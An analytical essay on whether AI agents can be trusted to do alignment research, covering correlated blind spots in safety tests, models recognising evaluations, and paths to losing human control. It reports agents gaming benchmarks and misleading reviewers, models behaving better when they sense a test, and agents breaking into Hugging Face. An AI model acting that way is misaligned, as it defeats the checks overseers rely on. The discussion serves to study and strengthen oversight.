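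At each stage, the research must produce what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be free of any objective that it pursues covertly and strategically. If the estimated likelihood is high enough, the company deploys the model and puts it to work on the next assessment. The plan needs a trustworthy first model and correct assessments from then on. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%.

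This could fail if the agents sabotaged the research, or if nobody found a way to align the next model, though in the second case the company would at least know it had a problem. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, and that the company might deploy a dangerous model because of it.

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are easy to check. Others have no clear criteria but cause few problems because almost anyone can judge them, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult tasks are those that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether.

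Two tasks of this difficult kind are central to any safety assessment. The first is deciding what the measurements mean. A company can't safely test a very capable model by giving it a real opportunity to do something catastrophic, so it has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, and then judge how much these reveal about the real risk. The second is combining many uncertain results into a single estimate.

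People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden objectives in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some of the agents' research may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow.

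A flaw can also spread through the research itself. Suppose an agent invents an honesty metric that rewards models for admitting trivial mistakes but overlooks serious ones. Every later project that tries to improve scores on this metric will inherit the flaw, even if its own experiments are perfect.

Physicists abandoned the aether because new experiments exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on correcting mistakes this way, because a company might discover its mistake only after it has deployed a misaligned model. This is the weakest part of their argument when applied to current systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI survived, investigated and changed its safeguards, so it did learn from the failure. The argument is much stronger for a model that could do irreversible damage the first time an assessment is wrong.

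It is also unclear how to train agents to do better. Developers might train them on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to the difficult ones. Carlsmith has suggested studying how models generalise so that developers can predict when this will work. Without such predictions, developers would have to check the agents' work on the difficult tasks, which they cannot do. Developers could also break a difficult judgement into easier parts, for example by having two agents debate it in front of a person. Some of those parts would still require difficult judgements, and existing methods do not combine uncertain answers well when the same mistake may affect several of them.

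### Five tests with one blind spot

Combining evidence sounds like a technical detail, but getting it wrong can change the result enormously. Suppose a successor has a 10% chance of being misaligned before anyone tests it. There are five tests, each of which misses a misaligned model 20% of the time, and an aligned model always passes. If the successor passes all five, the chance that it is misaligned is

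0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9),

where m is the probability that a misaligned model passes every test. If the tests make their mistakes independently, m is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.004%.

Suppose instead that half of each test's misses come from one blind spot that all five tests share. A misaligned model then has a 10% chance of passing every test because of the blind spot. Otherwise, each test has about an 11% chance of missing it, which keeps each test's overall miss rate at 20%. This makes m slightly above 0.1, and the chance that a model is misaligned after passing all five tests is about 1.1%, some 300 times higher than if the tests missed independently.

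| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment, independent misses | Chance of misalignment, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.000001% | 1.1% |

This can happen even when each test is exactly as reliable as its designers say, because the only mistake is in how they combine the results. Since the tests share a blind spot, the second is useful but further tests of the same kind add almost nothing. Agents that can produce hundreds of tests in a week will make this worse if people judge how much they know by the number of tests.

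The assumption that half of the misses overlap may seem pessimistic, but it is consistent with measured errors in AI models. It implies a correlation of 0.44 between the misses of any two tests, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same average correlation between the errors of six leading models from four companies when the models judged which of two answers was better.

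Three of these models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been by chance. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. For ten judges built from smaller open models, the correlation was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to 3.5. This does not mean that 3.5 judges would vote as accurately as ten, only that the agreement of all ten is much weaker evidence than it looks.

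Picking the best model from each company may not reduce shared errors much. In one study, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Both studies found more overlap among accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Harder questions explained little of that trend.

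Adding smaller open models as judges is a partial remedy. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models, so adding five of them to the six leading judges doubled the amount of independent information. But the small judges were wrong about a third of the time, and the mixed group's majority votes were slightly less accurate than those of the three best models alone. A company might do better to have a weaker model look for disagreements that people then examine, instead of giving it a vote.

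The comparison with safety tests is loose, because choosing the better of two answers is very different from looking for a hidden objective. The result also depends on how the errors overlap. If the 0.44 came from many partial overlaps instead of one complete blind spot, five passes might leave a chance of about 0.5% (using the beta-binomial, a standard model for such overlaps), which is about half of 1.1% but still more than 100 times the figure for independent tests.

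Research by AI agents may have shared blind spots for the same reason that their judgements do. If ten papers by copies of the same agent all rely on the same theory of how models behave, a mistake in the theory undermines all ten. Human scientists share theories and fashions too, but they have had different teachers, while copies of one agent share weights and training. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provided a small example of the problem, when a second opinion from the same model made an account less accurate.

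### Models that recognise tests

Almost all tests of behaviour could share a weakness, because a misaligned model might pass them all by recognising when it is being tested and behaving well. In the example, if a misaligned model would recognise every test and behave well in it, the chance of misalignment would stay at 10% however many tests the model passed.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. According to Anthropic figures reported by Lermen, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 mentioned this in about 9% of cases during automated audits, and Mythos Preview in about 1%. But when Anthropic looked at Mythos Preview's internal activity, it found signs of this recognition in 29% of transcripts. People who read only what a model writes may therefore greatly underestimate how often it recognises a test.

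A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. To find out whether recognition affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the corresponding internal activity and saw modest increases in misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them, though apparently not most of it.

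Other evidence is less one-sided. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Another 2025 study found that reasoning models were *more* likely to give unsafe answers when they thought they were being tested. That same year, researchers who tested models for Google DeepMind's safety work concluded that the models did not yet show worrying levels of stealth or awareness of their situation. These models are now old, and a study of open models found that awareness of tests increases predictably with a model's size.

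Handing evaluations over to AI agents could make it easier for the models being tested to recognise the tests. A person might spot a crude clue, such as the revealing file name. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can also identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a successor might recognise tests written by its predecessor from stylistic patterns that people cannot see. Standard alignment tests have already failed to distinguish the reward-seeking model that Anthropic deliberately trained from its ordinary models.

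### Ten failures with known tests

The best evidence that AI agents can improve alignment comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

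For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the existing research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings and tried again. Each benchmark score was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would therefore score zero, instead of the 33% that an ordinary average would give.

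They also made it hard for the agents to succeed by cheating. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each problem stayed secret throughout. The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they learned its result, and a monitor compared the description with the code. The evaluators rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

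For each of the ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke it. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, as we would expect if a single benchmark is easy to satisfy without solving the underlying problem.

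Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year. On all seven problems the researchers addressed, the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test and revise it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could afford many agents even if each were much worse than a person.

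Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model so that random variation might give it a higher score. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step (some runs did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

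This is reassuring, but Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and did the final review of suspected cheating, so it may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined reward-seeker might tamper with the scoring or hide unfavourable results.

The study also shows how similar several agents' research can be. About 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of the methods for reducing power-seeking trained it to prefer one answer over another. The agents followed the existing literature, as people do, and sometimes switched when another approach scored better. But if the usual approach has a flaw that the benchmarks do not measure, nearly all of this work shares it.

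In the part of the study closest to real AI R&D, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only write training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the early version's alignment score to 65% with only about 2,400 examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

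So one AI system has already shaped a more capable one, apparently for the better. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten problems. The researchers rejected any method that made the model better at recognising tests, which guards against one way of raising the score without improving the model. They did not check whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning, which companies use heavily to make models more capable.

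Chen and colleagues chose known problems partly because work on them is safer to automate. A good benchmark shows whether an agent's method works, so nobody has to judge it from the agent's arguments. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which agents help decide what to measure and what the results mean. A new kind of misalignment has no benchmark at first, so agents have nothing to optimise. It may also be too rare or too mild in current models for anyone to have looked for it.

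The same difference could make alignment research fall behind. Lermen argues that agents speed up capability research more than alignment research because capability results are easier to score, and because a model can hide bad intentions but can't pretend to solve a problem it can't solve. Some alignment failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would slow testing. Five agents can try 150 methods in two days if each trial takes about half an hour, but they would need about three months if each trial took three days.

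## Do these failures lead to a lasting loss of human control?

People have so far contained every serious failure of AI agents that has become public. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, and researchers who pass a bad trait from one model to another can delete the second model. A lasting loss of control would require either that AI systems become able to stop people from correcting them, or that people come to depend on AI so heavily that correcting it would do too much harm.

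### A fast path and a slow one

AI systems might become that capable quickly if automated research speeds up AI progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They fear that misaligned systems could corrupt the development of their successors or break out of containment. Agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face might then keep running on networks of computers outside the company that people could not easily remove.

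Human control depends less on how fast AI improves than on what fails to keep up with it. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI capabilities may speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its cybersecurity incidents. If AI progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would cover as much progress as two and a half years do now.

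*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower path that doesn't require any AI system to deceive or attack anyone. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of this work better or more cheaply, people lose some of the influence that came with being needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens' taxes. Each decision to hand work to AI may be sensible for whoever makes it, since those who refuse fall behind their competitors. But the losses of influence reinforce each other, because people with less economic power also find it harder to defend their political power.

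The two paths require different things:

| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| What AI must be able to do | Nearly all AI R&D, and enough else to resist people | Most of the work that gives people influence |
| What drives the process | Each model speeds up the development of the next | Handing over decisions saves money or wins an advantage |
| What must be wrong with the AI | A dangerous aim or fault that survives testing | Possibly nothing |
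| Why correction fails | It comes too late, or the AI prevents it | People lack the skills, influence or will to take decisions back |
| Who would have to act to stop it | A few companies and governments | Many institutions at once |
| Likely duration | Months or years | Years or decades |

An intelligence explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient for the fast path. A misaligned system might become dangerous at today's pace of AI progress, and people might stay in control of an explosion if the systems driving it were aligned or well contained.

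Chan and colleagues warn that a state or company with a decisive lead in AI could escape the checks that now limit its power. This isn't quite the same as losing control to AI, because somebody would still control the AI, but it would still be dangerous for everyone else.

### Twenty million researchers

An AI company that fully automates its research could have an enormous AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI R&D tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. It also assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

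A larger workforce doesn't guarantee ever-faster progress, because research gets harder once people have used up the easy ideas. Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

E is the amount of research labour, λ sets how much extra labour helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation, better software supplies proportionally more labour, so E grows in proportion to A, the level of software. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

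Estimates from the history of three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages of λ and β, which give an r of about 1.4, and assume that the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as now. Changing λ while keeping everything else the same shows how much depends on r:

| r | First doubling (months) | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
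|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 75 |

With an r of 1.4, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With an r of 0.8, the same nine doublings take more than six years, and each one takes longer than the one before. Nine doublings make software about 500 times as efficient, slightly less than the gain from 2019 to 2026 on one simple measure. The compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 over that period, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

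We cannot determine from the available data which row is right. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Computing power was also growing rapidly when the data were collected, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, so the true r could be higher. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

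The calculation is also conservative in that it starts from today's pace and ignores any sudden jump when millions of automated researchers join the thousands of people who now do this work. But it assumes that full automation has already happened and that computing power and data never run short.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to estimate how close AI companies are to what they call self-sustaining acceleration. This means that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. The condition is that a chain of three effects multiplies to more than 1:

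(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

Each of these is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The economists estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, on a scale based on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on Epoch's index has to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive.

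The economists calculate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points on the index, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, while a 15% gain per point would multiply it by 4. So the feedback seems too weak to sustain itself, although it appears to be getting stronger.

Even weak feedback makes progress faster. With 9%, the three effects multiply to 0.59. A 1% improvement in efficiency would lead to another 0.59%, then another 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is therefore compatible with feedback that is not self-sustaining. Faults that pass from one model to the next add up in the same way as these improvements.

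The economists call their result a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and changing one input reverses it. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, but they also cite an estimate that it falls to a tenth. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has grown that much faster than the economists assume, each unit of effort has achieved less. The 9% also rests on the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts. It is therefore hard to say which side of the threshold the companies are on, but they seem close to it.

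An acceleration could also start and then end. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI agents are good at improving only one, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain to a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, because agents are probably better at improving programs they can test quickly than at inventing new designs for models.

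Progress might also stay narrow. AI systems could become much better at optimising code and at other tasks with easily checked results, without improving nearly as much at the tasks that matter for most of the economy. This is only partly reassuring for human control, because breaking into a computer is also a task with an easily checked result.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists write that they do not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

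### Chips, experiments and time

Computing power may be the most important limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments and other training. Twenty million automated researchers could propose far more experiments than the company could run.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, replied to this objection in 2025. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI systems could gradually speed up the steps that hold them back. This works if small experiments are enough, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If a company that can run 100 experiments a month doubles its efficiency, it could run 200 of the same kind. But its next model is also effectively twice as large, and experiments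 large enough to be informative about it use up the whole gain, so the company can still run only 100 a month.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do this. But small experiments would miss the ideas that work only at large scale.

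Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, so a company could not make a year's progress in five weeks by training each new model from scratch. It would have to improve one model repeatedly through post-training, or learn to reach the same capability with much less training. It is unclear how far either approach can go.

Data could be a further limit, since the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In programming and mathematics, models can practise on problems whose solutions a computer can check, but biology experiments take time, however quickly an AI system can think of them. AI R&D is more like programming, which is one reason to expect it to accelerate before most other research.

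These limits make an explosion less likely and would probably slow it down. But people could lose control even if progress sped up much less. If progress became only three times as fast and then levelled off, a company that takes three months to notice a failure would be responding to models that are already out of date by what would be nine months of progress at today's pace.

### Forecasts for 2027

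The AI Futures Project became well known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates.

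Then METR published its findings about Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as they had predicted in their scenario for five months later. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A company with AI like this would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

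Changing a forecast in response to important evidence is reasonable, but this change depends heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

The group's forecasting record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that by early 2026, measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. By July, a preliminary analysis put the figure at about 75%. The forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred, but they were closer than people who had expected almost no change. Others had expected too little progress. The blogger thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in the Hugging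 Face investigation, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Other forecasts fall in the same range. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year instead of treating it as one possibility. The same post reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, considers it possible that AI systems will take control within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better.

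Most of these are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and only Christiano's directly concerns a loss of control. A company with superhuman AI researchers would have much more to lose from a misaligned model, but its executives could still decide what to train and switch the agents off. To predict a lasting loss of control, one also has to believe that a dangerous aim would survive the company's tests and that people would fail to act on what they saw. The evidence on those two points is much less direct than the evidence on speed.

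### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea of a sudden takeover in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did. But electricity took decades to transform factories, because owners had to redesign buildings, machines and jobs before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. They argue that AI research can speed up invention, but adoption is limited by how quickly people and organisations can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

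They also argue that a capable system isn't automatically powerful. It gains power when people give it access, money or authority, and organisations can withhold these until it has proved reliable in less important work. Auditing, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes can then keep even a very capable system under control. Aviation and nuclear power have developed many such methods.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that AI researchers disagree in much the same way about their own use of AI. Some see it as the beginning of the feedback loop that Good described in 1965, while others see a more mundane change, like the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

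The strongest evidence for the normal-technology view comes from the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If people have hardly begun to hand their work over to AI, the slow path, in which they lose their influence by handing over most of it, is unlikely to happen quickly.

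But the argument is much weaker inside AI companies, where the people who invent new agents also build the tools and use them, often within days. They don't have to persuade a cautious customer or wait for a regulator. The share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude leads rose from about 1% to about a quarter in five months, far faster than electricity spread. So AI might remain a normal technology in hospitals and banks but not in the companies that build it.

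Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that what an AI system does inside a company stays there until somebody deploys the system. The Hugging Face incident is a counterexample, since agents that nobody had deployed broke into another company. But the incident was limited, and people shut the agents out. Even an extremely capable system might need a long time to do anything decisive in the physical world. Chan and colleagues concede that experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technological progress.

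The normal-technology view also assumes that organisations will insist on reliability before giving up control. They often do, but at the software company that set out to double its output, AI was reviewing most of the code within ten months, though nobody had shown that this was safe. This fits the slow path quite well. Nobody forced the company to make the change, and it could still reverse course. Whether it could in ten years would depend on how many of its staff still knew how to review code and whether its competitors had also reversed course.

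### Can people fix each fault in time?

A common objection to the fast path is that people notice failures and repair them. Aviation became very safe this way, and AI companies have responded to their incidents with new safeguards. AI also helps with the repairs, as when Claude made hundreds of fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors at Anthropic. AI's ability to find problems might keep up with its ability to cause them.

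This is probably right for most faults, but a single exception could be enough to cause a lasting loss of control. Suppose a company has 1,000 serious faults a year, catches 99% in time, and can't undo the effects of one in every thousand that it misses. It misses ten faults a year, so the chance of an irreversible one is about 1% a year. If agents do ten times as much work and produce ten times as many faults, the chance rises to about 10%, even if the company still catches 99%. To bring it back down to 1%, the company would have to catch 99.9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that a company can have a long record of successful repairs and still face a large risk. It also shows that the company can lower the risk a great deal by making mistakes easier to undo.

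Repairs also have to remove the cause of a failure, or they will work only until a more capable system finds a way around them. When OpenAI closed the gap that its agents were using in July 2026, the agents soon found another because they still had a reason to look.

It is also uncertain whether AI will help defenders as much as it helps the systems that cause trouble, and Chan and colleagues expect this to depend on the field. In computer security, both sides work digitally and can speed up together. In biology, AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Inside an AI company, nearly everything is digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up, as long as the company spends enough of its agents' time on safety and those agents are trustworthy.

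### Speculation and self-interest

Some critics call the whole argument speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor use this word for risks where we don't know whether the true probability is zero. By that standard, the final step of the fast path is speculative, since nobody has observed it or anything close to it. The earlier steps are much less speculative, because agents have already attacked an outside company to pass a test and, if METR is right, AI has already sped up research at Anthropic. The prediction that people will always regain control is also an extrapolation, since it is based on systems that were too weak to stop them.

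Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. At a Paris conference in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says about AI. According to Huang, Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Huang said safe development has to happen in the open: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

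Warnings can help the companies that issue them, by making their products sound powerful and by encouraging strict rules that may keep out smaller competitors. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, agrees that people should treat insiders' predictions with caution for this reason, but says that independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio also expect superintelligence soon. Most of the people who wrote the GovAI paper don't work for AI companies either. Huang has an interest too, because a slowdown would probably reduce demand for his chips. Since both sides have something to gain, it makes sense to look at the evidence, and Huang's complaint about dark rooms is a good argument for letting outsiders see more of it.

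In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, a figure that covers more than loss of control. Earlier that year, he wrote that because AI can eventually help to make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted by Whitfill and Wu). A company that believes this has a reason to hurry, since it could lose that advantage by stopping to check. Anthropic, his company, takes a more cautious official position, saying that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

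Pachocki is in a similar position at OpenAI. While directing research towards recursive self-improvement, he put his name to the GovAI paper, which recommends that governments prepare ways to constrain the process. One would expect this from somebody who thinks that stopping unilaterally would leave frontier AI to others, though some people will see it as hypocrisy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold the most pessimistic view. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They believe that developers cannot choose such a system's goals and that people would get no second attempt, so they call for an international ban. Their argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI progresses, but it does require that training gives a system lasting goals of its own. Experiments so far have shown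 this much less clearly than they have shown cheating and bad habits.

At the other extreme, Yann LeCun wrote in 2024 that before worrying about controlling AI that is much smarter than us, we would need at least a hint of how to design something smarter than a house cat. He thinks language models lack even a cat's understanding of the physical world, and that engineers will build safety into better designs as they develop them. He may be right that language models lack this understanding, but AI research does not require it, and language models have become very useful for that research since 2024. LeCun's argument is a better reason to doubt that such systems could run factories and power stations without people, which an AI system would need to do to keep control for long.

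### What other researchers expect

Surveys show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but the numbers are not very reliable. In the largest survey, from October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI.

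The more specific outcome cannot be more likely than the general one, so at least one of these medians must be misleading. Different people answered the two versions of the question, and the wording probably made them think of different things. Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. The survey also took place before AI agents did a substantial share of AI R&D.

Lermen cites a smaller set of interviews that dealt directly with automated research, in which Field and colleagues spoke to 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most serious and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about when it would happen and whether it would lead to runaway improvement. The interviewers chose them for their prominence, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

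Neither group has special expertise in how governments, companies and the public will respond, and for the slow path that response matters at least as much as the technology. The surveys are reasonable evidence that more than a few people share the worry, but we can't tell from them whether the true probability is 1% or 30%.

### Disagreements about facts and about choices

Some of these disputes should become easier to settle. Companies could test whether small experiments predict how large models behave, and how much of their progress continues when compute stays the same. They could also measure how often agents' faults carry over to their successors. People whose views on the speed of AI progress conflict with the results would then have to change those views or find new reasons for them.

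Better data may not settle what to do. Suppose two people agree that there is a 5% chance of a lasting loss of control, and that a year's pause would reduce this to 4%. One thinks a permanent loss for all of humanity would be so bad that this reduction is worth a year without new medicines. The other cares more about people who would die waiting for those medicines, or fears what governments would do with the power to enforce a pause. Chan and colleagues share some of the concern about government power, and mention that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

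People also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Christiano and MIRI want developers to show that they can keep control before they go further. Critics of a pause would rather wait for stronger evidence of danger, because people have feared many technologies that turned out well. Some critics also accuse Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI deliberately, and Amodei replied to them at length in November 2026. In *AI #196*, thezvi instead believes that the company has no plan, and suggests that people should perhaps not build very powerful AI if they cannot do so without giving up power to it.

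Narayanan and Kapoor distrust policies that rest on estimates like 5% and 4%, because nobody can measure such probabilities. They prefer measures that help in many possible futures, such as better defences against cyberattacks and institutions that can recover from shocks. This approach makes sense if most failures leave people a chance to recover, as they all have so far. It offers much less protection if people can't recover from the first failure of a sufficiently capable system. The disagreement over policy therefore depends partly on whether people could recover from such a failure, which nobody can safely test.

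## How could people tell that control is slipping, and keep it?

A company can test whether its staff still catch the mistakes its current AI agents make, although nobody can safely test whether people would regain control of a very capable system. Researchers have proposed several ways to test staff, but companies have published little of the information such tests would provide. The laws and promises made so far mostly let companies decide what people must still check.

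### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

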